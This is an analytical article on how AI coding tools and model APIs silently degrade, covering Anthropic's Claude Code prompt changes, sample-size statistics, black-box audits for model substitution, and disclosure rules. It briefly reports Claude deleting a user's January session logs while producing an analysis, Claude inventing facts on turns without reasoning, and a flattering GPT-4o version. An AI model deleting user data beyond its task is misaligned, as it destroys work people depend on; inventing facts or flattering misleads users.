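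Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, although the company already knew the code had a serious bug. It did not report how many false warnings Opus 4.7 gives on working code.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

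The line passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, the company ran ablations on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

When many prompt lines are tested on several evaluations, one drop of 3% could appear by chance. The drop appeared for two models, which makes chance less likely, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the evaluation or the results of the other evaluations. Removing the line was sensible even if the drop might have been due to chance, since the company lost little by letting its agent be wordy for a while longer.

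Limiting how much text a coding agent writes can plausibly make its code worse, because the notes it writes between commands become part of the conversation and it can draw on them later. If the agent finds that two functions share a setting but has no room to write this down, it may have to work it out again or may overlook it.

Anthropic wrote that the line did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", without naming them. Suppose another engineer adds an instruction to write plans in the text between commands instead of in a separate list. By itself this does no harm, because the agent has plenty of room. The length limit is also harmless by itself, because the plan is in the list. With both, the agent has to fit its plan into 25 words. Invented scores on a coding evaluation might look like this:

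| | Plans in a separate list | Plans in the text |
|---|---|---|
| No length limit | 80 | 80 |
| Length limit | 80 | 77 |

Each engineer tests one edit against the old prompt, finds a score of 80 before and after, and approves it. The released prompt contains both edits and scores 77. Statisticians call the extra effect of combining the edits an interaction, which here is 77 − 80 − 80 + 80 = −3.

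Ablation on the finished prompt detects this. Removing either line raises the score from 77 to 80, so each appears to lower the score by 3 points. But the two lines together lower it by only 3 points, and the company needs to remove just one. A test from three weeks earlier can't detect this if a colleague has edited the prompt since. Such edits are most likely to pile up in the weeks before a new model's release.

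By June 2026, Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, an outside collection, listed 515 separate prompts used in the product. They form 132,355 pairs, too many to test. Engineers can instead compare the complete new prompt with the last released one, a single comparison that includes every interaction among the new edits. They need to try removing lines only if the score has fallen. This method requires an evaluation that can detect the damage, which was also missing in April.

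Anthropic wrote the line because Opus 4.7 was more talkative than its predecessor, but it also applied the limit to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A Reddit user cited by InfoQ claimed that instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after 20 April. The user pointed to phrases such as "short and concise", which differ from the line with the word limits, so both accounts may be true. The user had also written a script to counteract the instructions and said it helped. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed five suspected problems at once, and the only evidence that it worked is one person's impression.

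### Seven weeks of complaints

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem. Many employees were using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, which differed slightly from the customers' version. The three changes also affected different people at different times, as had the overlapping server faults of 2025.

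Some users had meanwhile gathered their own evidence. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzed 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Press reports attribute the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that Claude had moved from reading code before acting to editing straight away. Claude had produced the analysis, and had also deleted the January logs, which contained much of the work done before the decline.

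According to the analysis, thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped storing visible reasoning in its local files, so anyone analyzing those files could mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking. He also named two changes that could have reduced thinking. One was the medium default, which he dated to 3 March, too late to affect the February figure. The other was adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn.

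Adaptive thinking is not among the three causes in Anthropic's account, but there is some evidence that it did harm. In a later reply, bcherny reported on five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and had been right on turns with deep reasoning. bcherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. One person said this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts soon reported more bad answers with it off. Five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was, but they suggest that the three published faults do not fully explain the decline, particularly for people who had noticed it in February.

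By then Anthropic had closed the GitHub issue containing the original analysis, and users objected that the company was acknowledging a problem only in Hacker News comments. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting" people who raised concerns. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) puts about seven weeks between the first change and the explanation, and calls the degradation silent. That description is unfair for the effort default, which Anthropic had announced in the product, but reasonable for the lost reasoning.

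Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most need a signal during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. Anthropic could have posted such a notice in March without further engineering. It would have risked alarming people about a fault that might not exist, but it might have saved some of them days of looking for the problem in their own code. On 23 April the company reset usage limits for all subscribers, which compensated them for drained allowances but not for lost work.

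### What Anthropic changed this time

Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every edit to the Claude Code system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. It built tools that make prompt edits easier to review, and wrote guidance to limit model-specific edits to the intended model. It also promised that more employees would use the exact public build, and that any change that might trade intelligence for something else would get a soak period, broader evaluations and a gradual rollout. The September 2025 remedies had focused on better tests and did not include a slower release.

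These controls would probably have caught the length limit. They would have been less likely to catch the caching bug, because the engineers saw that change as an efficiency improvement that wouldn't make answers worse. The soak period applies only when someone recognises that a change might reduce intelligence, so it can miss the changes nobody suspects, which may be the most dangerous. Having more staff use the public build would have helped only somewhat, because the display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions there too. A gradual rollout of the effort default might have shown the strength of the complaints sooner, but Anthropic would still have had to decide how much quality to give up for speed.

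Anthropic did not specify how long a soak period lasts or what share of users receives a change first, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps its promise. The largest known prompt edit since then went better than April's. Ashley (2026), in *Anthropic's 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt*, reports that by July Anthropic had removed more than 80% of the Claude Code system prompt for its Claude 5 models, with no measurable loss on its internal coding evaluations. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic explains that examples tend to constrain the newer models.

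A shorter prompt is also easier to test because fewer lines can interact. But the length limit had also passed internal evaluations with "no measurable loss", so how reassuring that result is for the shorter prompt depends on how much Anthropic has broadened those evaluations.

Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* (2026) shows that the company was still working on idle sessions on 30 October, when it extended a feature called idle compaction to more versions of the product. When a conversation of over 200,000 tokens sits idle, Claude Code writes a summary and uses it in place of the conversation if the cache has expired by the next message. This saves more than dropping old reasoning did, but it can also lose more, because the summary may omit a detail from the user's instructions.

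In an entry of 4 November, Anthropic removed a recent fix that had preserved the model's earlier thinking when people resumed conversations begun in older versions, and warned that this thinking "can now be dropped". The need for a fix suggests that a milder form of the spring's problem had come back. This time Anthropic warned users in advance, although in one line of a very long list.

Two days later, Anthropic added a setting that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, so every flag keeps its built-in value. A team can use it to prevent some changes between updates, and two colleagues with the same version can more easily work out why their results differ. None of these entries shows whether a change went through a soak period or an ablation, so the evidence that the controls held is mostly the absence of another incident on the same scale.

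### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI had faced similar complaints about its rival tool, Codex, the previous autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation of reports that the tool had got worse around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. The team had found nothing wrong in its own use of the tool or in its main product metrics. It told users its plan for the investigation a week before publishing the results on 31 October.

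The team moved all of OpenAI's internal use to the setup that customers had, about six months before Anthropic promised to do the same for a larger share of its staff. It removed more than 60 feature flags and began removing 80 more, because each flag could make two users' setups differ. An improved feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. A separate group then spent a week thinking up possible causes and testing them one at a time.

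They found several small faults and no large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI took it out of service. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When Codex ran out of room for a conversation, it replaced the text with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that its work got worse each time. More sessions were reaching that point, so users could experience a decline even if OpenAI had changed nothing. Tests of two months of prompt edits found no harm.

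An investigation can miss a large fault. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, a security measure that ran before the main program started introduced a fault in version 0.43.0, released on 1 October. OpenAI's evaluations did not reveal it, even though they covered every version from 0.40 onwards and so included releases from before and after the change. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and dates the fix to the following day, 100 days after the release.

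## How many observations it takes to notice a change in behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI both had trouble telling real faults from the complaints they always get. Counting failures carefully may not solve this, because a fault that spoils a small share of answers barely changes the average. A company may have to grade hundreds of thousands of answers to be sure the average has changed, though a few dozen can be enough if they come from the right subset.

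### The formula

Suppose a company grades every answer in two groups, such as a canary and its control, as a success or a failure. The statistics website Select Statistics gives the usual formula for the number of answers *n* that each group must contain:

*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The true success rates of the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual results vary. This variation is greatest when half the answers succeed, and more variation means the company needs more answers. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many answers.

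The value of *z*ₐ determines how often the test raises a false alarm. A value of 1.96 gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The value of *z*ᵦ determines the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. A value of 0.84 gives 80% power. The 5% false alarm rate and 80% power are conventions, and they are the defaults for the *power twoproportions* command in Stata, a widely used statistics program.

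The test raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. The observed difference varies around the true one, so the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger for 80% of samples to raise an alarm. The two values are therefore added, giving 2.8. The variance of the observed difference is the bracketed terms divided by *n*, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for *n* gives the formula.

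### One fault, three sample sizes

This example is based on the misrouting of Claude requests in 2025. It uses the misrouted shares Anthropic reported, 0.8% and 16%, with invented success rates of 95% on the right servers and 80% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall success falls from 95% to 0.992 × 95% + 0.008 × 80% = 94.88%.

| Comparison | Success rates | Graded requests per group |
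|---|---|---|
| All traffic, before and after 0.8% is misrouted | 95% and 94.88% | about 523,000 |
| All traffic, before and after 16% is misrouted | 95% and 92.6% | about 1,580 |
| Right servers and wrong servers | 95% and 80% | 73 |

The harm to each misrouted request is the same in every row. In the first row, however, 992 of every 1,000 requests are unaffected and dilute that harm, and the company needs about 7,000 times as many graded answers as in the last row. At one cent per graded answer, the first comparison costs over $10,000 and the last costs $1.46.

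The company can make the last comparison without knowing in advance which requests went wrong, as long as it records which server answered each one. A random sample of about 9,100 requests will contain roughly 73 misrouted ones, and the company can grade those along with 73 others. But it should compare requests of similar length. Long-context servers usually handle long requests, which may be harder, so a lower success rate there could be normal.

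A company therefore has to monitor each route, version and platform separately. Monitoring each route separately would have made the misrouting of 2025 much easier to see. The stray Thai words came from one kind of chip, and the lost tokens appeared with a new version of the sampling code.

Splitting the answers into groups produces more false alarms because it requires more comparisons. Four models on three hardware platforms, each with two routes, make 24 groups. If the company tests each group at the 5% level, it has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 24. This raises *z*ₐ to about 3.08 and the sample in the last row from 73 to about 142. Testing all 24 groups then takes fewer than 7,000 graded answers, still far fewer than one comparison of overall averages requires. A company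 that repeats the tests every hour needs an even stricter threshold.

The formula also assumes independent observations. With sticky routing, 73 messages might come from only five conversations, and a single difficult task could account for most of the failures. Taking one message from each conversation avoids this.

### Faults that more data won't reveal

If a metric rewards a fault, a larger sample increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. When OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4o in April 2025, users preferred the flattering one. A test with ten times as many users would have measured that preference more precisely and made the launch look even safer.

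More data also doesn't help if the test never creates the conditions for the fault. The caching bug in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a million short test sessions would not have revealed it, but a few dozen with a long break in the middle might have.

A grader may also fail to detect a change in behaviour. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on programming tasks. Both had success rates below 10%, so a pass-or-fail grader would score them nearly the same. But one wrote plausible code that didn't work but that a programmer could repair, while the other produced unusable nonsense, such as the word "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks.

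### Rerunning old questions on a new prompt

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. For language models, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which a company reruns whenever it changes the prompt template, the model or the underlying documents. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and more biased results, and don't require the new answers to match the old ones word for word.

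Asking the same questions under both prompts makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old prompt succeeds on 380 of 400 questions and the new one on 368, a drop from 95% to 92%. With separate questions for each prompt, the formula requires about 1,055 per group to detect this drop reliably. If both prompts get the same questions, the engineer can ignore those where the result didn't change. If the new prompt broke 20 answers and repaired eight, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

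Even when results drop after a prompt change, the drop may have little to do with what the new instruction means. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tested ten variants of each prompt on two small open models. The variants differed only in whitespace, which can change how the text divides into tokens. Results changed by −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points on Qwen3-4B and by −1.7 to +4.2 on Phi-4-mini.

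The 3% drop that led Anthropic to remove a line from Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 was about as large as some of these shifts, although Claude is a much larger model. Before blaming a particular instruction, an engineer should therefore also test a few meaningless edits. If those change the score just as much, the new prompt may still be worse on this test, but there is little reason to think the instruction's meaning caused the drop.

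Other studies suggest which edits deserve more testing. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that reordering a template's tokens was more likely to make a model sensitive than altering a few of them. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that adding instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with lower scores in mathematics. Product prompts contain many such phrases, but the finding is weak evidence against them in general because one dataset accounted for part of the effect.

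A small ablation can easily miss a real effect. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model solves a word problem whose prompt asks it to convert the units and also to report a smaller number than it calculated. Removing the second instruction changed none of five answers. Five answers are too few to show that the instruction has no effect. Even if removing it changed 45% of answers on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no change in five.

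Removing the unit conversion changed all five answers, four to 60 and one to 30. For the answer of 30, the model had followed the instruction to report a smaller number, so that instruction, which had seemed useless, did have an effect once the unit conversion was gone.

A single score for the whole test can also hide a regression. *CASPER* (2026) argues for tracking slices, which are groups of related cases that a model should handle about equally well, because one failed case may be chance and the overall average is too coarse. *ReCatcher* (2025), a tool for comparing models that write Python code, found that GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing imports. A company that looked only at an average might upgrade without noticing that regression.

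### Comparing answers from outside

Users and researchers usually can't see which server or version answered them, so they have to work from the text they receive and, with some APIs, the probabilities of a few tokens.

An early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. OpenAI openly offered these as different versions, so the study measured differences in behaviour between them, not whether a supposedly fixed model had changed in secret. *ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. Such monitoring is expensive to keep up. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

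Gao and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether an API gives the same distribution of answers as a reference copy of the model. An auditor sends the same prompts to both several times and counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the API also match at 12, but an API answer and a reference answer match at only 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the models were the same, all three averages would be about 12 and the statistic would be near zero.

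To find out whether 6 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the API differs from the reference. The auditor doesn't have to judge which answers are better, so the test also works for tasks without a correct answer.

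With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

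*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results from the same kind of test. Its power to detect quantization stayed below 20% for smaller models. When only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version, its power for larger models fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. So 77.4% is not a safe estimate for other models and conditions.

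Other methods that use only text did no better at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version of a model, but the classifiers identified the correct version only about half the time, no better than chance. The versions' benchmark scores were usually close too. On one difficult science test, the quantized version of Llama 3 70B scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%. Checking for exact matches has the opposite problem, because it raises false alarms. Even with random sampling turned off, answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

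### Watching a single token

If an API returns token probabilities, a much cheaper test is possible. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, so they average ten requests from each period and randomly regroup the results to test whether the averages differ.

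They evaluated the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It scored 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every altered model looks more suspicious than every unaltered one. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. A set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, which is not clearly worse than the new method given the margins of error. The new method's main advantage over ordinary questions is therefore its price, since hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

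The researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints and found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, and one of xAI's 14 did. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two, including xAI, did not reply, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities.

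*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs only text. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied for first place, like "weight" and "age" in the rounded version of the paracetamol example. At temperature zero, the model answers these prompts sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. A tiny change in the model's weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

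If two tokens are still equally likely, three samples will all match 25% of the time, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The samples would match on all five prompts by chance only about once in a thousand tests. With five prompts and three samples of each, the method scored 0.9 in tests on altered models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a completely different model.

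Neither method would have helped much in the best-known cases of 2025. Both monitor an API, and edits to a chat app's system prompt don't affect the API. Both are also designed to detect changes that affect every request. With 16% of requests misrouted, only two or three of the 15 samples would have come from the wrong servers, too few to shift the result much.

### When a substitute answers only some requests

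Some newer audits examine each answer separately. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the API once and generate many answers to it with a local copy of the model. They then rank the API's answer among the local ones by how predictable its words are to the local copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many API answers near one end mean that something differs. The prompts can be ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the audit and send it to the real model. But the auditor needs the model's weights, which rules out Claude and the main models behind ChatGPT.

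Another difficulty is that honest providers also run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how unlikely each answer is under a local copy of the model. It adjusts for temperature, so that a setting that affects all the answers doesn't look like a substitution, then counts the answers that remain highly unusual. With 200 requests, it raises an alarm if there are more than about five to eight of these, depending on the model and answer length.

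The audit's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The researchers also adapted the two earlier tests, one by Gao and colleagues and one by Zhu and colleagues, and adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation. In the settings where the researchers compared them, the adapted tests detected none of these substitutions.

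The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of 400 requests. A provider that fails to upgrade some of its servers could therefore easily escape notice. The audit also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% of tests with long ones, so an alarm can mean that a provider changed the system prompt rather than the model.

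Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask endpoints for random digits or coin flips, because each model gives some answers more often than others, in its own pattern. Before contacting the suspect endpoint, they decide how many requests they need. When a substitute model handled 30% of requests, they detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. The 85% average covers only pairs of models that differed enough for the method to work.

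They also estimate what share of an endpoint's traffic the substitute handles. Suppose 1% of the real model's answers look unusual and 60% of the substitute's do. If 12.8% of the endpoint's answers look unusual, the substitute's share is (12.8 − 1) / (60 − 1), or 20%.

Looking for unusual answers scales better than comparing averages as a substitute model's share of requests shrinks. Suppose the substitute produces a telltale answer half the time and the real model never does. If the substitute handles 10% of requests, an auditor needs 32 requests for an 80% chance of seeing at least one telltale answer. If it handles 5%, the auditor needs 64. Halving the share therefore doubles the number of requests needed, whereas it roughly quadruples the number needed to compare averages. Similarly, a company monitoring its own product needs far fewer observations to notice a change by checking for Thai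 characters in English answers than by tracking a quality score.

An alarm doesn't prove dishonesty. Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and attributed this to real differences in precision and software. Passing a test doesn't prove that a provider is serving the right model, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' method on resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass applies only to the answers sampled. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

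Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution. A protected area of the chip would prove to users which weights and software are running, and in their test, using it reduced total output by less than 3% when the server was busy. But providers would have to adopt it, and it would reveal only substitutions. It would not have exposed the compiler bug that made Claude drop its most probable words, because those servers were running the code Anthropic had meant to install.

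## What users and regulators are told about such changes

A company can announce a change much more easily than outsiders can detect it. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have each disclosed some information, such as system prompts, release notes, labels showing which model answered, or dated model names, but all of these leave gaps. The main AI laws do little to fill them because they mostly require disclosure when a company releases or substantially modifies a model.

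### Published prompts

Anthropic publishes the most about its system prompts. It began in August 2024 with prompts that were already six weeks old, and *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) reports that it promised to include later changes too. Its pages now keep old versions next to the current ones, each with a date but no explanation, so outsiders have to guess why a line changed. For example, Anthropic added a long passage against reproducing song lyrics to the Fable 5.1 prompt within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence.

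Willison's software checks the pages once a day and summarises the differences. It found that the Fable 5.1 prompt no longer had rules against thanking people for reaching out or inviting them to keep talking. Those rules were meant to discourage dependence on Claude. The product may still have them, since they may have moved to a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish.

Another gap concerns reminders that Anthropic inserted into long conversations in 2025. According to UX Magazine's *the long conversation problem*, users reported that every long conversation with Claude eventually turned into a discussion of the reminders. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), which marks the changes between versions, shows that the company added the long-conversation reminder to its list of possible reminders in the 18 January 2026 version. The published prompts name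 the reminders but do not include their text, so Anthropic can rewrite a reminder without changing the published prompts.

UX Magazine objected more to the reminders interrupting conversations than to their secrecy, and pointed out that other companies' content filters work invisibly. Hiding the reminders better would have made conversations smoother, but users would have found it even harder to work out why Claude's tone had changed.

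OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex but not those for ChatGPT. Even developers who write their own prompts may not see everything the model receives. Willison (2025) reports in *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that in August 2025 he asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, although he hadn't supplied it. He concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt. Including the date is harmless, but developers can't tell what else such a prompt contains.

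xAI seems to have stopped updating Grok's published prompts in autumn 2025. Google apparently doesn't publish the prompt of its Gemini app, since Willison named only Anthropic among the major labs that do.

Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, but outsiders can extract them from the program that users install. By 17 April 2026, Piebald had logged the prompt changes across 157 versions, and it updates the log within minutes of each release. Users could have seen that week's 25-word limit in such a log almost immediately, but they could not have learned from it that the limit made Claude's code worse.

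### Release notes and labels

Release notes cover the changes that a company knows about and considers important. OpenAI often announces new features promptly in its notes but takes longer to report mistakes. In January 2026, it accidentally shortened ChatGPT's thinking time at one setting, and users waited 25 days for an explanation.

Users learn of a change sooner from a label because it appears with the answer. ChatGPT has marked some rerouted replies, and Claude Fable 5 notified users when its classifiers sent their requests to Opus 4.8, according to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*. In the same article, Boris Cherny of Anthropic admitted that the classifiers were "trigger-happy". A notice doesn't prevent unnecessary rerouting, but it stops programmers from blaming their own requests for weaker answers.

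A label identifies the model but not the system prompt version, the effort level or the type of server. Every answer affected by the August 2025 misrouting could truthfully have been labeled "Claude Sonnet 4".

### Model names with dates

Developers who have tested their software with one version of a model don't want the provider to replace it overnight. Providers therefore offer dated names, and a developer who always requests the same one has "pinned" the model. A program that requested `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` was asking for Google's preview of 25 March 2025. OpenAI's undated name `chatgpt-4o-latest`, by contrast, openly moved to each new version.

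In May 2025, Google redirected the March name to a newer preview, dated 6 May. Google disclosed this in the launch article. A participant in a Hacker News discussion with arnaudsm quoted its statement that the March version "now points to the most recent version". API responses also gave the name of the May model in a field called `modelVersion`. But a developer whose program already worked had little reason to read a launch article. One developer in the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* had spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code before learning of the redirection.

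Other participants sent identical requests to Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, with randomness turned down as far as possible, and compared the text, token counts and token probabilities. Requests using the March and May names returned completely different results, so the March name still led to the March model on Vertex AI. Developers using the same dated name were therefore getting different models on two Google platforms.

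Developers disagreed about whether the replacement was worse. Some in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* thought the May version followed instructions better. Others cited a public test of recall in long fiction, in which the March model had scored 90% at 120,000 tokens. After the redirection, the March preview scored almost the same as the May one, while an experimental March version that Google had not redirected still did much better. One team reported that its internal evaluations now failed consistently. In Techzine, a developer named Darcy complained that his app for people seeking help could no longer use the settings it needed to handle sensitive content.

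A date in a model's name suggests that the name will keep referring to the same model, even for a preview. Google's best defence is that developers who build on previews accept some instability. Running old models also takes chips that could serve the new one. But Google could have switched the old name off after a warning. Programs that still used it would then have failed, which is more disruptive than a redirection but impossible to overlook. According to the thread's title, Google responded formally after eight days. It kept the practice, though, and a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirms that the May name was later redirected too.

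Anthropic's API model names have become less informative. The name for Opus 4.5 ended in a date, `20251101`, but newer models have undated names such as `claude-opus-5`. An undated name can still refer to one fixed set of weights, but developers have to check the documentation to know whether it does.

Pinning a model version can fix the weights, but the provider may still change the sampling code, the compiler or the routing. The server faults of 2025, for example, affected Claude models that developers had requested by dated names.

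### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for such models took effect in August 2025, and under its original timetable the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

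Under that chapter, a company's report to the EU's AI Office on a powerful new model must include the system prompt. The company must update the report if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the model's most serious risks no longer holds. The code's examples of changes that could trigger an update include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. They don't include editing the system prompt, though an edit could require an update if it removed a safeguard against, say, help with biological weapons. An edit that made the model flattering or careless normally wouldn't require one. The code's incident reports cover outcomes such as deaths, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure, whatever change caused them.

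California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define the phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law defines these models by the computing power used to train them, including later fine-tuning, so a modification most naturally means a change to the weights. On that reading, rerouting a request to another existing model would not require a new report.

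The phrase could arguably be read more broadly. Anthropic relied on the Claude app's system prompt to deal with most of the safety shortcomings of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including worse answers in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. When a company relies on a prompt for part of a model's safety, deleting a paragraph of that prompt can undo what the company's safety report describes. But SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophic risks, so a court might well find such a deletion outside its scope. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

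US federal purchasing rules mention system prompts explicitly. Vought (2025), in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructs agencies to request certain documents from anyone selling them a language model, such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card. "System-level prompts" appear only in a second list, of items an agency may request if it decides it needs more information. Agencies had to update their procedures by 11 March 2026, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

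The memo's wording on later changes is weak, since agencies only "should similarly consider" requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds "enhancements, features, or components". An agency that obtained the Opus 5 prompt of 30 October 2026 would have had an outdated text ten days later, and it is doubtful whether a reworded paragraph counts as a component. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo more generally for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An earlier memo, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), encourages agencies to require a rollback when a new version misses their performance standards. Such a requirement would help with a faulty prompt if the contract treats a new prompt as a new version.

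In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, proposed stricter requirements. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required AI systems to record "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale". It would also have required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one, which would have helped in a case like Google's.

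The same draft required notice within seven days of identifying certain harmful changes to a service, without limiting these to changes in the model. It covered changes that materially increase bias, or that decrease safety guardrails or "behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage or the performance or truthfulness of outputs". This sentence has two possible readings. Either a drop in performance is enough, or a drop matters only if the contractor has loosened a constraint. The choice would decide several of the cases of 2025 and 2026, had they involved a government contract:

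| Change | Only weaker constraints count | Any material loss of performance counts |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions added to Grok, July 2025 | Notice | Notice |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | No notice | Notice |
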